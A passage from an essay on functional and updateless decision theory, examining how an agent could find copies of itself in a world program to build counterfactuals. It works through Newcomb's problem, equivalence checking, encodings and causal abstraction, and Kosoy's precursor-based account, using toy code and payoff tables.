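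The question does come back, but in a finite world it takes a form that a circuit checker can work on. The checker can find predictors that compute the agent function, but not those that reach their prediction another way, for example by reasoning that agents of this type usually take one box.

### Candidates that the checker cannot settle

A solver with a time limit will leave some candidates undecided. If k are undecided, the agent might have to replace any of up to 2^k sets of points, since each candidate may or may not be a copy. There are fewer sets if the checker has proved some of these candidates equivalent to each other, since those are either all copies or all not. The choice of action is settled only if the same action is best for every set.

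With one undecided candidate there are two sets to compare. Suppose the solver runs out of time on the predictor in Newcomb's problem at observation 11:

| If the predictor is | Closed box only | Both boxes | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| a copy | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | closed box only |
| not a copy | 0 | 1,000 | both boxes |

The two rows disagree, so the agent can't choose without a verdict or a guess about the predictor.

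Now suppose the solver does recognise the predictor but runs out of time on a second one, which pays a bonus of $500 if it outputs 1. At 11 it does output 1:

| If the second predictor is | Closed box only | Both boxes | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| a copy | 1,000,000 | 1,500 | closed box only |
| not a copy | 1,000,500 | 1,500 | closed box only |

Here the agent can take the closed box without finding out whether the second predictor is a copy.

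An agent with many undecided candidates can check all the sets together instead of one by one. It gives each candidate a switch that selects either the candidate's own output or the inserted policy. It then builds two versions of the world circuit with the same switches but different policies, and uses a solver to check whether any setting of the switches makes the second policy earn more. With 30 undecided candidates, a single query covers about a billion sets, although the solver may run out of time on it as well.

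If the sets disagree, the agent could estimate the probability q that the undecided candidate is a copy. In the first table, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q on average and taking both is always worth 1,000, so one box is better if q is above 0.1 per cent. The threshold is the same if the predictor's own output is 0. Even weak evidence of a match therefore justifies taking one box, and agreement between the predictor and the agent on a few thousand random observations might well be enough. But q is the probability that a mathematical statement is true, and there is no agreed method for assigning such probabilities. An opponent could also design a program to pass random tests.

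### An agent that checks itself

So far, the agent has been the small circuit x AND y, and someone else has run the procedure. At observation 11, that person finds that one box is better, but the agent takes both. An agent that ran the procedure itself would compute a different function, one that outputs whatever the procedure recommends. The predictor in the example would then be a copy only if the two functions happened to agree. The agent's code would also contain the whole procedure, including the SAT solver, so it would have to compare each candidate with something as large as itself.

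Self-reference is the easy part of constructing the counterfactual. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that a program can use quining to contain an accurate description of itself, and that it can use a variable for its own output without knowing the value.

The agent cannot find out what it computes by running itself, because each simulation would have to contain another. It also cannot write out its own circuit. For a program that runs for a million steps, the circuit has about 10^12 small pieces, far more than the agent could list in a million steps.

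The agent has to reason about its own code without expanding it. If a predictor calls the same solver with the same arguments, the agent can treat the solver as an unknown function and still prove that both calls return the same result, much as Kleene algebra with tests leaves basic actions uninterpreted. This method should work well for compiled or reorganised copies of the agent. The method fails for a predictor that uses a different solver, unless the agent finds a short proof that the two solvers always lead to the same choice.

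An agent with much more time than its opponent can run the opponent's code, but this may backfire. In an example from *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, one with 10^100 steps to decide and the other with vastly more. While working out the consequences of its options, the agent with more time is likely to simulate its opponent, learn the opponent's action and then defect. The post tentatively suggests that both agents turn themselves into a shared program that cooperates only if the other agent has done the same in time. By reacting to its opponent's action, the agent with more time has stopped computing the same function as its opponent, so even a perfect equivalence checker would no longer report a match.

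The checker's verdict can also change the function that it is about. Take Newcomb's problem without observations, and suppose the predictor is a program that always returns the same number, with 1 for the closed box alone and 2 for both. The agent takes one box if its checker says that the predictor is a copy, and both boxes if the checker says that it isn't:

| Predictor | Verdict | Agent returns | Is the verdict true? |
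|---|---|---|---|
| `return 1` | copy | 1 | yes |
| `return 1` | not a copy | 2 | yes |
| `return 2` | copy | 1 | no |
| `return 2` | not a copy | 2 | no |

Giving either verdict makes that verdict true with `return 1` and false with `return 2`, so no checker inside the `return 2` agent can always give a correct yes or no. Anyone outside the agent could still compare the two programs by running each once, because both always halt and return a single number.

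A sound checker avoids the contradiction by returning "Unknown" for `return 2`. If the agent treats unknown candidates as unrelated, it takes both boxes and gets $1,000, the most this predictor allows. But if the candidate is a real copy that the checker fails to recognise, the same default costs the agent $999,000.

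## Where does replacement go wrong even with a perfect equivalence test?

Even with a perfect equivalence test, which would never return "Unknown", an agent could still get a wrong counterfactual. Replacement works only if the agent's decision affects the outcome through the located copies and in no other way. It would wrongly alter a part of the world that matches the agent but doesn't depend on its decision, and it would miss a predictor that depends on the decision but isn't equivalent to the agent.

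### Worlds without inputs

Newcomb's problem, as Slepnev wrote it, has no inputs, so every call and variable in the program has a single value, and an equivalence test can only compare those values. This version adds a coin that landed before anyone built the agent (1 for heads, 2 for tails), and a prize that the agent would have won on tails:

```
def world4():
    coin = 1
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
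    prize = 2000000 if coin == 2 else 0
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0) + prize
```

If `agent()` returns 1, the coin has the same value as the agent and counts as a copy. Replacing every copy with 2 then turns the coin over as well:

| `agent()` in fact returns | Matching parts | 1 inserted | 2 inserted | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `agent()`, `agent2()`, `coin` | 1,000,000 | 2,001,000 | both boxes |
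| 2 | `agent()`, `agent2()` | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | closed box only |

The procedure recommends taking both boxes to an agent that takes one, and taking one to an agent that takes both, so no agent can consistently follow it.

In the circuit procedure, leaving the observation free kept unrelated gates out of the search. That doesn't help with an agent that observes nothing, but an agent that reads the source code of its world program takes the problem itself as input. One could therefore count a part as a copy only if it would also give the agent's answers in other problems. The coin would fail this test if the agent returned 2 in some other problem. Unfortunately, `agent2()` would also fail if its programmer had written it for this problem alone.

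This wider definition also raises a question from Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose a theory's decision function returns one action in problem P and another in problem P'. If we imagine it returning a different action in P, can we hold its action in P' fixed? If we can't, the theory may recommend an action in one problem because of the advantages of a different action in another. Replacement can hold the action in P' fixed, because the inserted policy is a lookup table and one entry can change without the others. But a real agent usually uses the same reasoning across problems, so a table with one altered entry may be a poor model of an agent that decides differently.

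Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* suggests a reply that doesn't need inputs. Before deciding, the agent normally can't infer what it will return, so it can't prove that `agent()` equals the coin, even if it knows the coin is 1. But it may be able to prove from the code that `agent()` equals `agent2()` without working out either value. The agent's ignorance of its own output then serves the same purpose as a free input, so only the predictor matches.

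This seems the best reply, although it makes the result depend on who is reasoning. A spectator who has already run the agent can prove that all three values are 1. To get the right counterfactual, the spectator would have to ignore every proof that relies on the agent's actual output, and it isn't obvious how to identify all such proofs.

### The optimiser that removes the agent

Suppose the agent returns 1, and someone runs an optimiser on the original Newcomb program. Optimisers often calculate a value in advance if it doesn't depend on any input. Depending on how far the optimiser goes, it could produce either of these:

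```
def half_optimised():
    return 1000000 + (1000 if agent() == 2 else 0)

def optimised():
    return 1000000
```

Both return the same number as `world()`, so all three programs are extensionally equivalent. But they lead to three different counterfactuals:

| World program | 1 inserted | 2 inserted | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| `world()` | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | closed box only |
| `half_optimised()` | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | both boxes |
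| `optimised()` | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | neither |

The second row is the causal decision theorist's answer, because the optimiser has already turned the prediction into a fixed number. The third row has nothing left to replace.

Adding code can do as much damage as removing it. If the agent returns 1, `return 1000000 + 5000000 * (agent() - 1)` is also equivalent to the original, but replacing `agent()` with 2 gives 6,000,000. Changing the 5,000,000 can make taking both boxes seem worth any amount. So the number a world program returns doesn't limit what the agent would have earned by acting differently.

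These rewrites rely on the agent's actual choice, but hiding the code of `agent()` from the optimiser would not prevent all of them. If the optimiser had to preserve the result whatever `agent()` returned, it would leave a direct call to `agent()` alone. But in `world2()` it could still read the code of `agent2()`, calculate that it returns 1, and produce `half_optimised()`. To prevent this, someone would have to label `agent2()` as a copy beforehand, which is what the search was supposed to find out.

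It is therefore safer to search the world program before anyone simplifies it. Nesov would probably accept that the wording of the program matters, because in his account the agent reconstructs dependence from the *definitions* of the agent and the world, and two definitions of the same number can describe different situations. Relying on the wording is reasonable if the program is a step-by-step simulation of a world in which a predictor runs. It is less reassuring if the agent has to infer the program from experience, because a learner that prefers the shortest program consistent with its data could settle on `return 1000000`.

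### Copies in another encoding

A copy may write its observations or actions differently from the agent, so a search has to allow some translations. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that no fact settles which ones are correct. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly where the first doesn't:

```
def calculator(a, b):            def foreign(a, b):
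    return a + b                     return -(a + b)
```

If the minus sign has its usual meaning abroad, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then negates the sum, which is a different algorithm. But if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. In MacAskill's view, the calculators are just two physical processes, and which algorithm each one runs depends on how we interpret its symbols. An agent following functional decision theory would then take one box or both depending on how we interpret the predictor's symbols.

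Replacement seems to work better on the calculators than this suggests. On the first reading, the sum in brackets inside `foreign` is a copy of `calculator`, and replacing that sum with a number v makes `foreign` return −v. On the second reading, the whole of `foreign` is a copy that writes v as −v, so replacing it also produces −v. The edited program therefore behaves the same on both readings.

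MacAskill's worry about accidental matches is harder to answer. Most accounts of computation rely on a mapping from physical states to computational states. There can be many such mappings, so one process may run many algorithms at once. If some process in the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, then supposing that the agent decided differently would also mean supposing a different economy.

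The number of accidental matches depends on which translations we allow. Take the agent that observes two bits and computes x AND y. There are 16 possible functions from two bits to one:

| Translations allowed | Functions that count as copies |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Swapping the two actions | 2 |
| Also swapping or inverting the observation bits | 8 |
| Swapping the actions on some observations but not others | 16 |

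The third row includes the unrelated gate x OR y, because x OR y equals NOT(NOT x AND NOT y). The last row even includes a constant, so every part of the world with one output bit would count as a copy.

A stricter test would compare outputs and also the effects of interventions. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose such a test for whether a system implements an algorithm. One translates the system's variables into new ones and groups these to form the algorithm's variables. Changing a variable in the algorithm must then have the same effect as a corresponding operation on the system. They were responding partly to Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who had argued that claims about what a system computes become trivial if almost any mapping is allowed.

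The result still depends on which translations are allowed. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a circuit receives two pairs of bits. It stores D1, which is 1 if the first pair is equal, and D2, which is 1 if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. The circuit doesn't store whether the second pair is equal, but D1 and D2 match exactly when it is, so a translation that combines them recovers the missing step. Geiger and colleagues ask whether we would want to say that this circuit implements an algorithm that checks each pair separately.

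Allowing too few translations causes the opposite problem. In earlier work on a neural network trained for a similar task, researchers could not match the algorithm's intermediate steps to groups of neurons, but they found the steps after rotating the space of the neurons' activations, a fairly modest translation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the translation, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer of the network loses information about the input. By this standard, a network that contains no copy of the agent could still count as implementing an algorithm that runs the agent as an intermediate step.

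They also trained translations of increasing complexity. To score a match, they took hidden values from a run on one input, inserted them into a run on another, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. One task was to read a sentence about two people and name the one who receives something. With a flexible translation, language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for this task, although the models couldn't do it. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible translation gave a nearly perfect match from the start. Linear translations, which include rotations, came close to a perfect match only once training was complete.

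A search could therefore require translations to be simple, and to keep working on observations that nobody used to choose them. The theorem guarantees neither. Sutter and colleagues point out that its translation needs perfect information about the network's hidden states and structure, which they describe as a form of extreme overfitting. Requirements like these would probably exclude the US economy. But there is no agreed limit on how complex a translation may be, and a limit strict enough to exclude every accident might also exclude some real copies. (Encrypted copies, for example, need a translation that looks arbitrary to anyone without the key.)

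Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, suggested that these counterfactuals may be subjective. Bayesians already accept that two reasonable people can represent the same problem with different probabilities. He conceded that additional indeterminacy is still a drawback, and that a successful account of computation shouldn't imply that every process contains very many algorithms. Treating the choice of translations as subjective removes the need for a single correct answer, but it wouldn't protect an agent from a bad choice. An agent that believes it controls the economy may give up real money for an imaginary benefit.

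The 2026 blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* restates the objection and argues that appealing to correlation can't answer it. Suppose a predictor checks only whether someone has a gene common among people who take both boxes. If any correlation between decisions and predictions were enough, functional decision theory would recommend taking one box here, although the decision doesn't affect the gene. The theory would then be a version of evidential decision theory, which chooses the action that would be the best news about the outcome.

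One commenter answered that an agent can suppose its own code returns a particular action and see what that implies about the other program. If you know what one of MacAskill's calculators displays, you can work out what the other displays, whatever the minus sign means. The commenter admitted that this test is useful only when deducing what a program does is easier than running it. The test is close to Nesov's approach, and it also depends on what the reasoner already knows. Another commenter replied that causal decision theory has a similar gap, because the standard theory of causal graphs doesn't explain what an intervention fundamentally is. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone decide which translations to allow.

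### Predictors that are not copies

The Prisoner's Dilemma opponent that worried Soares and Fallenstein does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. Replacement can handle this opponent if the program looks like this:

```
def mirror():
    if random() < 0.8:
        return agent()
    return opposite(agent())
```

If an action is inserted into both calls, cooperation is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defection is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperation is better when the opponent mirrors the agent more than 75 per cent of the time.

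Suppose the opponent runs unrelated code that agrees with the agent on 80 per cent of observations. A perfect equivalence test correctly finds no copy, so replacement treats the opponent's action as fixed and recommends defection. Treating the opponent as a noisy copy can also go wrong. If the agent cooperates on 80 per cent of observations, a program that always cooperates also agrees with it 80 per cent of the time. Defecting against that program earns 3, but an agent that mistook it for `mirror()` would cooperate and earn 2.

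The rate of agreement therefore can't show whether an opponent's action depends on the agent's. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a graph in which the opponent's action depends on both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness, and they noted that constructing one is harder than detecting perfect copies. If the opponent reads the agent's source code, one could give the opponent altered versions of that code and see whether its action changes. This test would distinguish an opponent with an imperfect model of the agent from one that always cooperates, but it requires knowing where the opponent gets its information.

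A predictor can also reason about the agent without running it:

```
def predictor():
    return 1 if proves("agent() == 1", max_length) else 2
```

This predictor searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the agent will take one box. It isn't a copy of the agent, because it returns 2 if the agent takes one box but proving so requires a longer proof. The best repair is to replace the agent's code inside the quotation with 1 or 2. The predictor then looks for a proof of `1 == 1` or `2 == 1` and finds one only in the first case, so replacement gives the usual payoffs of 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two.

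However, these figures describe an agent that simply returns a number and is therefore very easy to predict. If the real agent deliberates for so long that the predictor can't find a proof, the closed box is empty, and taking it alone earns nothing. The predictor responds to how the agent decides as well as what it decides, so replacing only the decision gives the wrong answer.

*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* suggests how an agent could deal with such a predictor if the predictor has basically the same source code but much less computing power. The agent should start with short proofs and small simulations, and increase its limits only if it needs to. It should then be able to prove early on that it and the predictor return the same action. If it stops there, its reasoning may also be short enough for the predictor to follow, although the post doesn't prove that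 this works.

MacAskill points out that most predictors wouldn't need anything like the agent's algorithm. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both:

```
def nationality_predictor(person):
    return 1 if person.country == "Scotland" else 2
```

If the predictor's accuracy is r for either choice, taking one box yields 1,000,000r on average and taking both yields 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000, so people who take one box do better if r is above 50.05 per cent. But the predictor contains no copy of the agent to replace, so an agent that uses replacement takes both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines functional decision theory, because the intuition in favour of one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

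Demski suggested that the theory could accept taking both boxes in such cases, which seems right for a replacement counterfactual. If someone built a Scottish agent with a different policy, the predictor would still look only at its nationality, and the agent would get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. The answer might change if the predictor learned its rule from a survey of Scots who all use the agent's decision procedure. A world program that included the survey would contain copies of the agent, and replacing them would change the rule, but a program that began after the survey would contain only the rule.

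MacAskill also objects that functional decision theory draws a sharp line where the world has no sharp difference. In a series of processes that gradually become more like a predictor, a tiny change at some point would switch the recommendation from taking both boxes to taking one. Under an equivalence test, for example, a predictor that differs from the agent only on a single observation that never occurs doesn't count as a copy, and this difference changes the advantage of taking one box from 999,000 to −1,000.

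Demski replied that ordinary theories also switch abruptly, for example when a small change in probability makes one action slightly better than another. But in those cases the two actions are almost equally good when the recommendation changes, which isn't true here. The search could remove this particular jump by ignoring observations that never occur. In a deterministic world, though, the agent may receive only one observation, and comparing programs on that observation alone would bring back accidental matches such as the coin.

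### Source code or origin?

Even a true copy may be the wrong thing to replace. Vanessa Kosoy describes what she calls the anti-Newcomb problem in *Identity and quining in UDT*. The predictor doesn't simulate the player at all. It simulates what an agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) would do in the player's place:

```
def anti_newcomb():
    box2 = 0 if udt() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (1000 if player() == 2 else 0)
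```

If the player is a UDT agent, `player()` and `udt()` are copies. Replacing both makes taking one box look better, so the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, because `udt()` still returns 1. Kosoy points out that a UDT agent in this situation would choose to modify itself if it could, though she doesn't conclude that causal decision theory is right. The equivalence test is correct here, but the agent's builder would have earned more by building a different kind of agent.

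Kosoy's diagnosis is that source code isn't enough to identify an agent, and that its origin matters too. The origin may be a programmer or an earlier version of the agent, which she calls the precursor. Instead of asking what would happen if its code returned a different action everywhere, the agent should ask what would happen if the precursor had produced a different program. Ordinary Newcomb's problem then looks like this:

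```
def history():
    code = precursor()
    box2 = 0 if run(code) == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (1000 if run(code) == 2 else 0)
```

Replacing the precursor's output changes both the prediction and the choice without any search for copies, so taking one box is better by 999,000. In the anti-Newcomb problem, the predictor runs `udt()` whatever the precursor produces, so only the player's choice changes and taking both boxes is better by 1,000. The coin in `world4()` and the US economy would also stay the same, since neither depends on what the precursor built.

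Kosoy then considers a predictor that simulates the correct decision theory, whatever that turns out to be, which she calls XDT. She expects the results to be:

| The predictor simulates | Player | Player takes | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT | UDT | closed box only | 1,000,000 |
| UDT | XDT | both boxes | 1,001,000 |
| XDT | UDT | both boxes | 1,000 |
| XDT | XDT | both boxes | 1,000 |

The last row looks bad for XDT. The commenter Manfred argued that an XDT agent should take one box there, because its decision controls the prediction and $1,000,000 is more than $1,000. Kosoy replied that the precursor can't change what XDT does. If XDT takes both boxes, the closed box is empty for every player, so no program the precursor could build would earn more than $1,000. They agree on the payoffs, but Manfred is evaluating which action the agent should choose, while Kosoy is evaluating which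 agent the precursor should build. Her precursor treats the simulation as fixed, much as a causal decision theorist treats the prediction as fixed.

Manfred also objected that a predictor can be designed to defeat any decision procedure, so losing in one problem proves little. Kosoy accepts that no theory can do best in every problem, but she wants one that does best whenever the payoff depends only on the agent's decisions. This excludes a world that destroys any machine running a certain algorithm, but she argues that it includes the anti-Newcomb problem, because all players who take the same boxes get the same amount.

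Making the proposal precise is harder. In Kosoy's first formula, the agent estimates its utility by assuming that the precursor produced a program with a given policy. If the predictor simulates an agent that uses the same formula, the player may suspect that its precursor's program also reasons this way. This links the player's choice to the simulation again, and in some cases the player takes one box. Kosoy avoids the link by having the agent assume that the precursor produced a lookup table, which doesn't reason. For an agent with many possible observations, the table would be astronomically large, so she replaces it with programs with short running times.

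Wei Dai raised the further difficulty that an agent with more computing power than its precursor could simulate the precursor and learn its actual output. The agent would then have to evaluate assumptions it knows to be false, which is the same problem that action counterfactuals had. Kosoy suggested that the agent estimate utilities with only as much computing power as the precursor had and use the rest to search through more policies, but she said she needed to think about this more.

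Another commenter worried that agents identified by their origin wouldn't cooperate with their copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kosoy replied that they would if their precursors were symmetric, because one precursor's output would then determine the other's. The agents wouldn't cooperate with a program that matched them by coincidence, and she thinks a rational precursor wouldn't want them to. But to know that two precursors are symmetric, an agent has to recognise that they compute the same function, possibly with different code in different languages. So it may have to find copies of its precursor instead of copies of itself.
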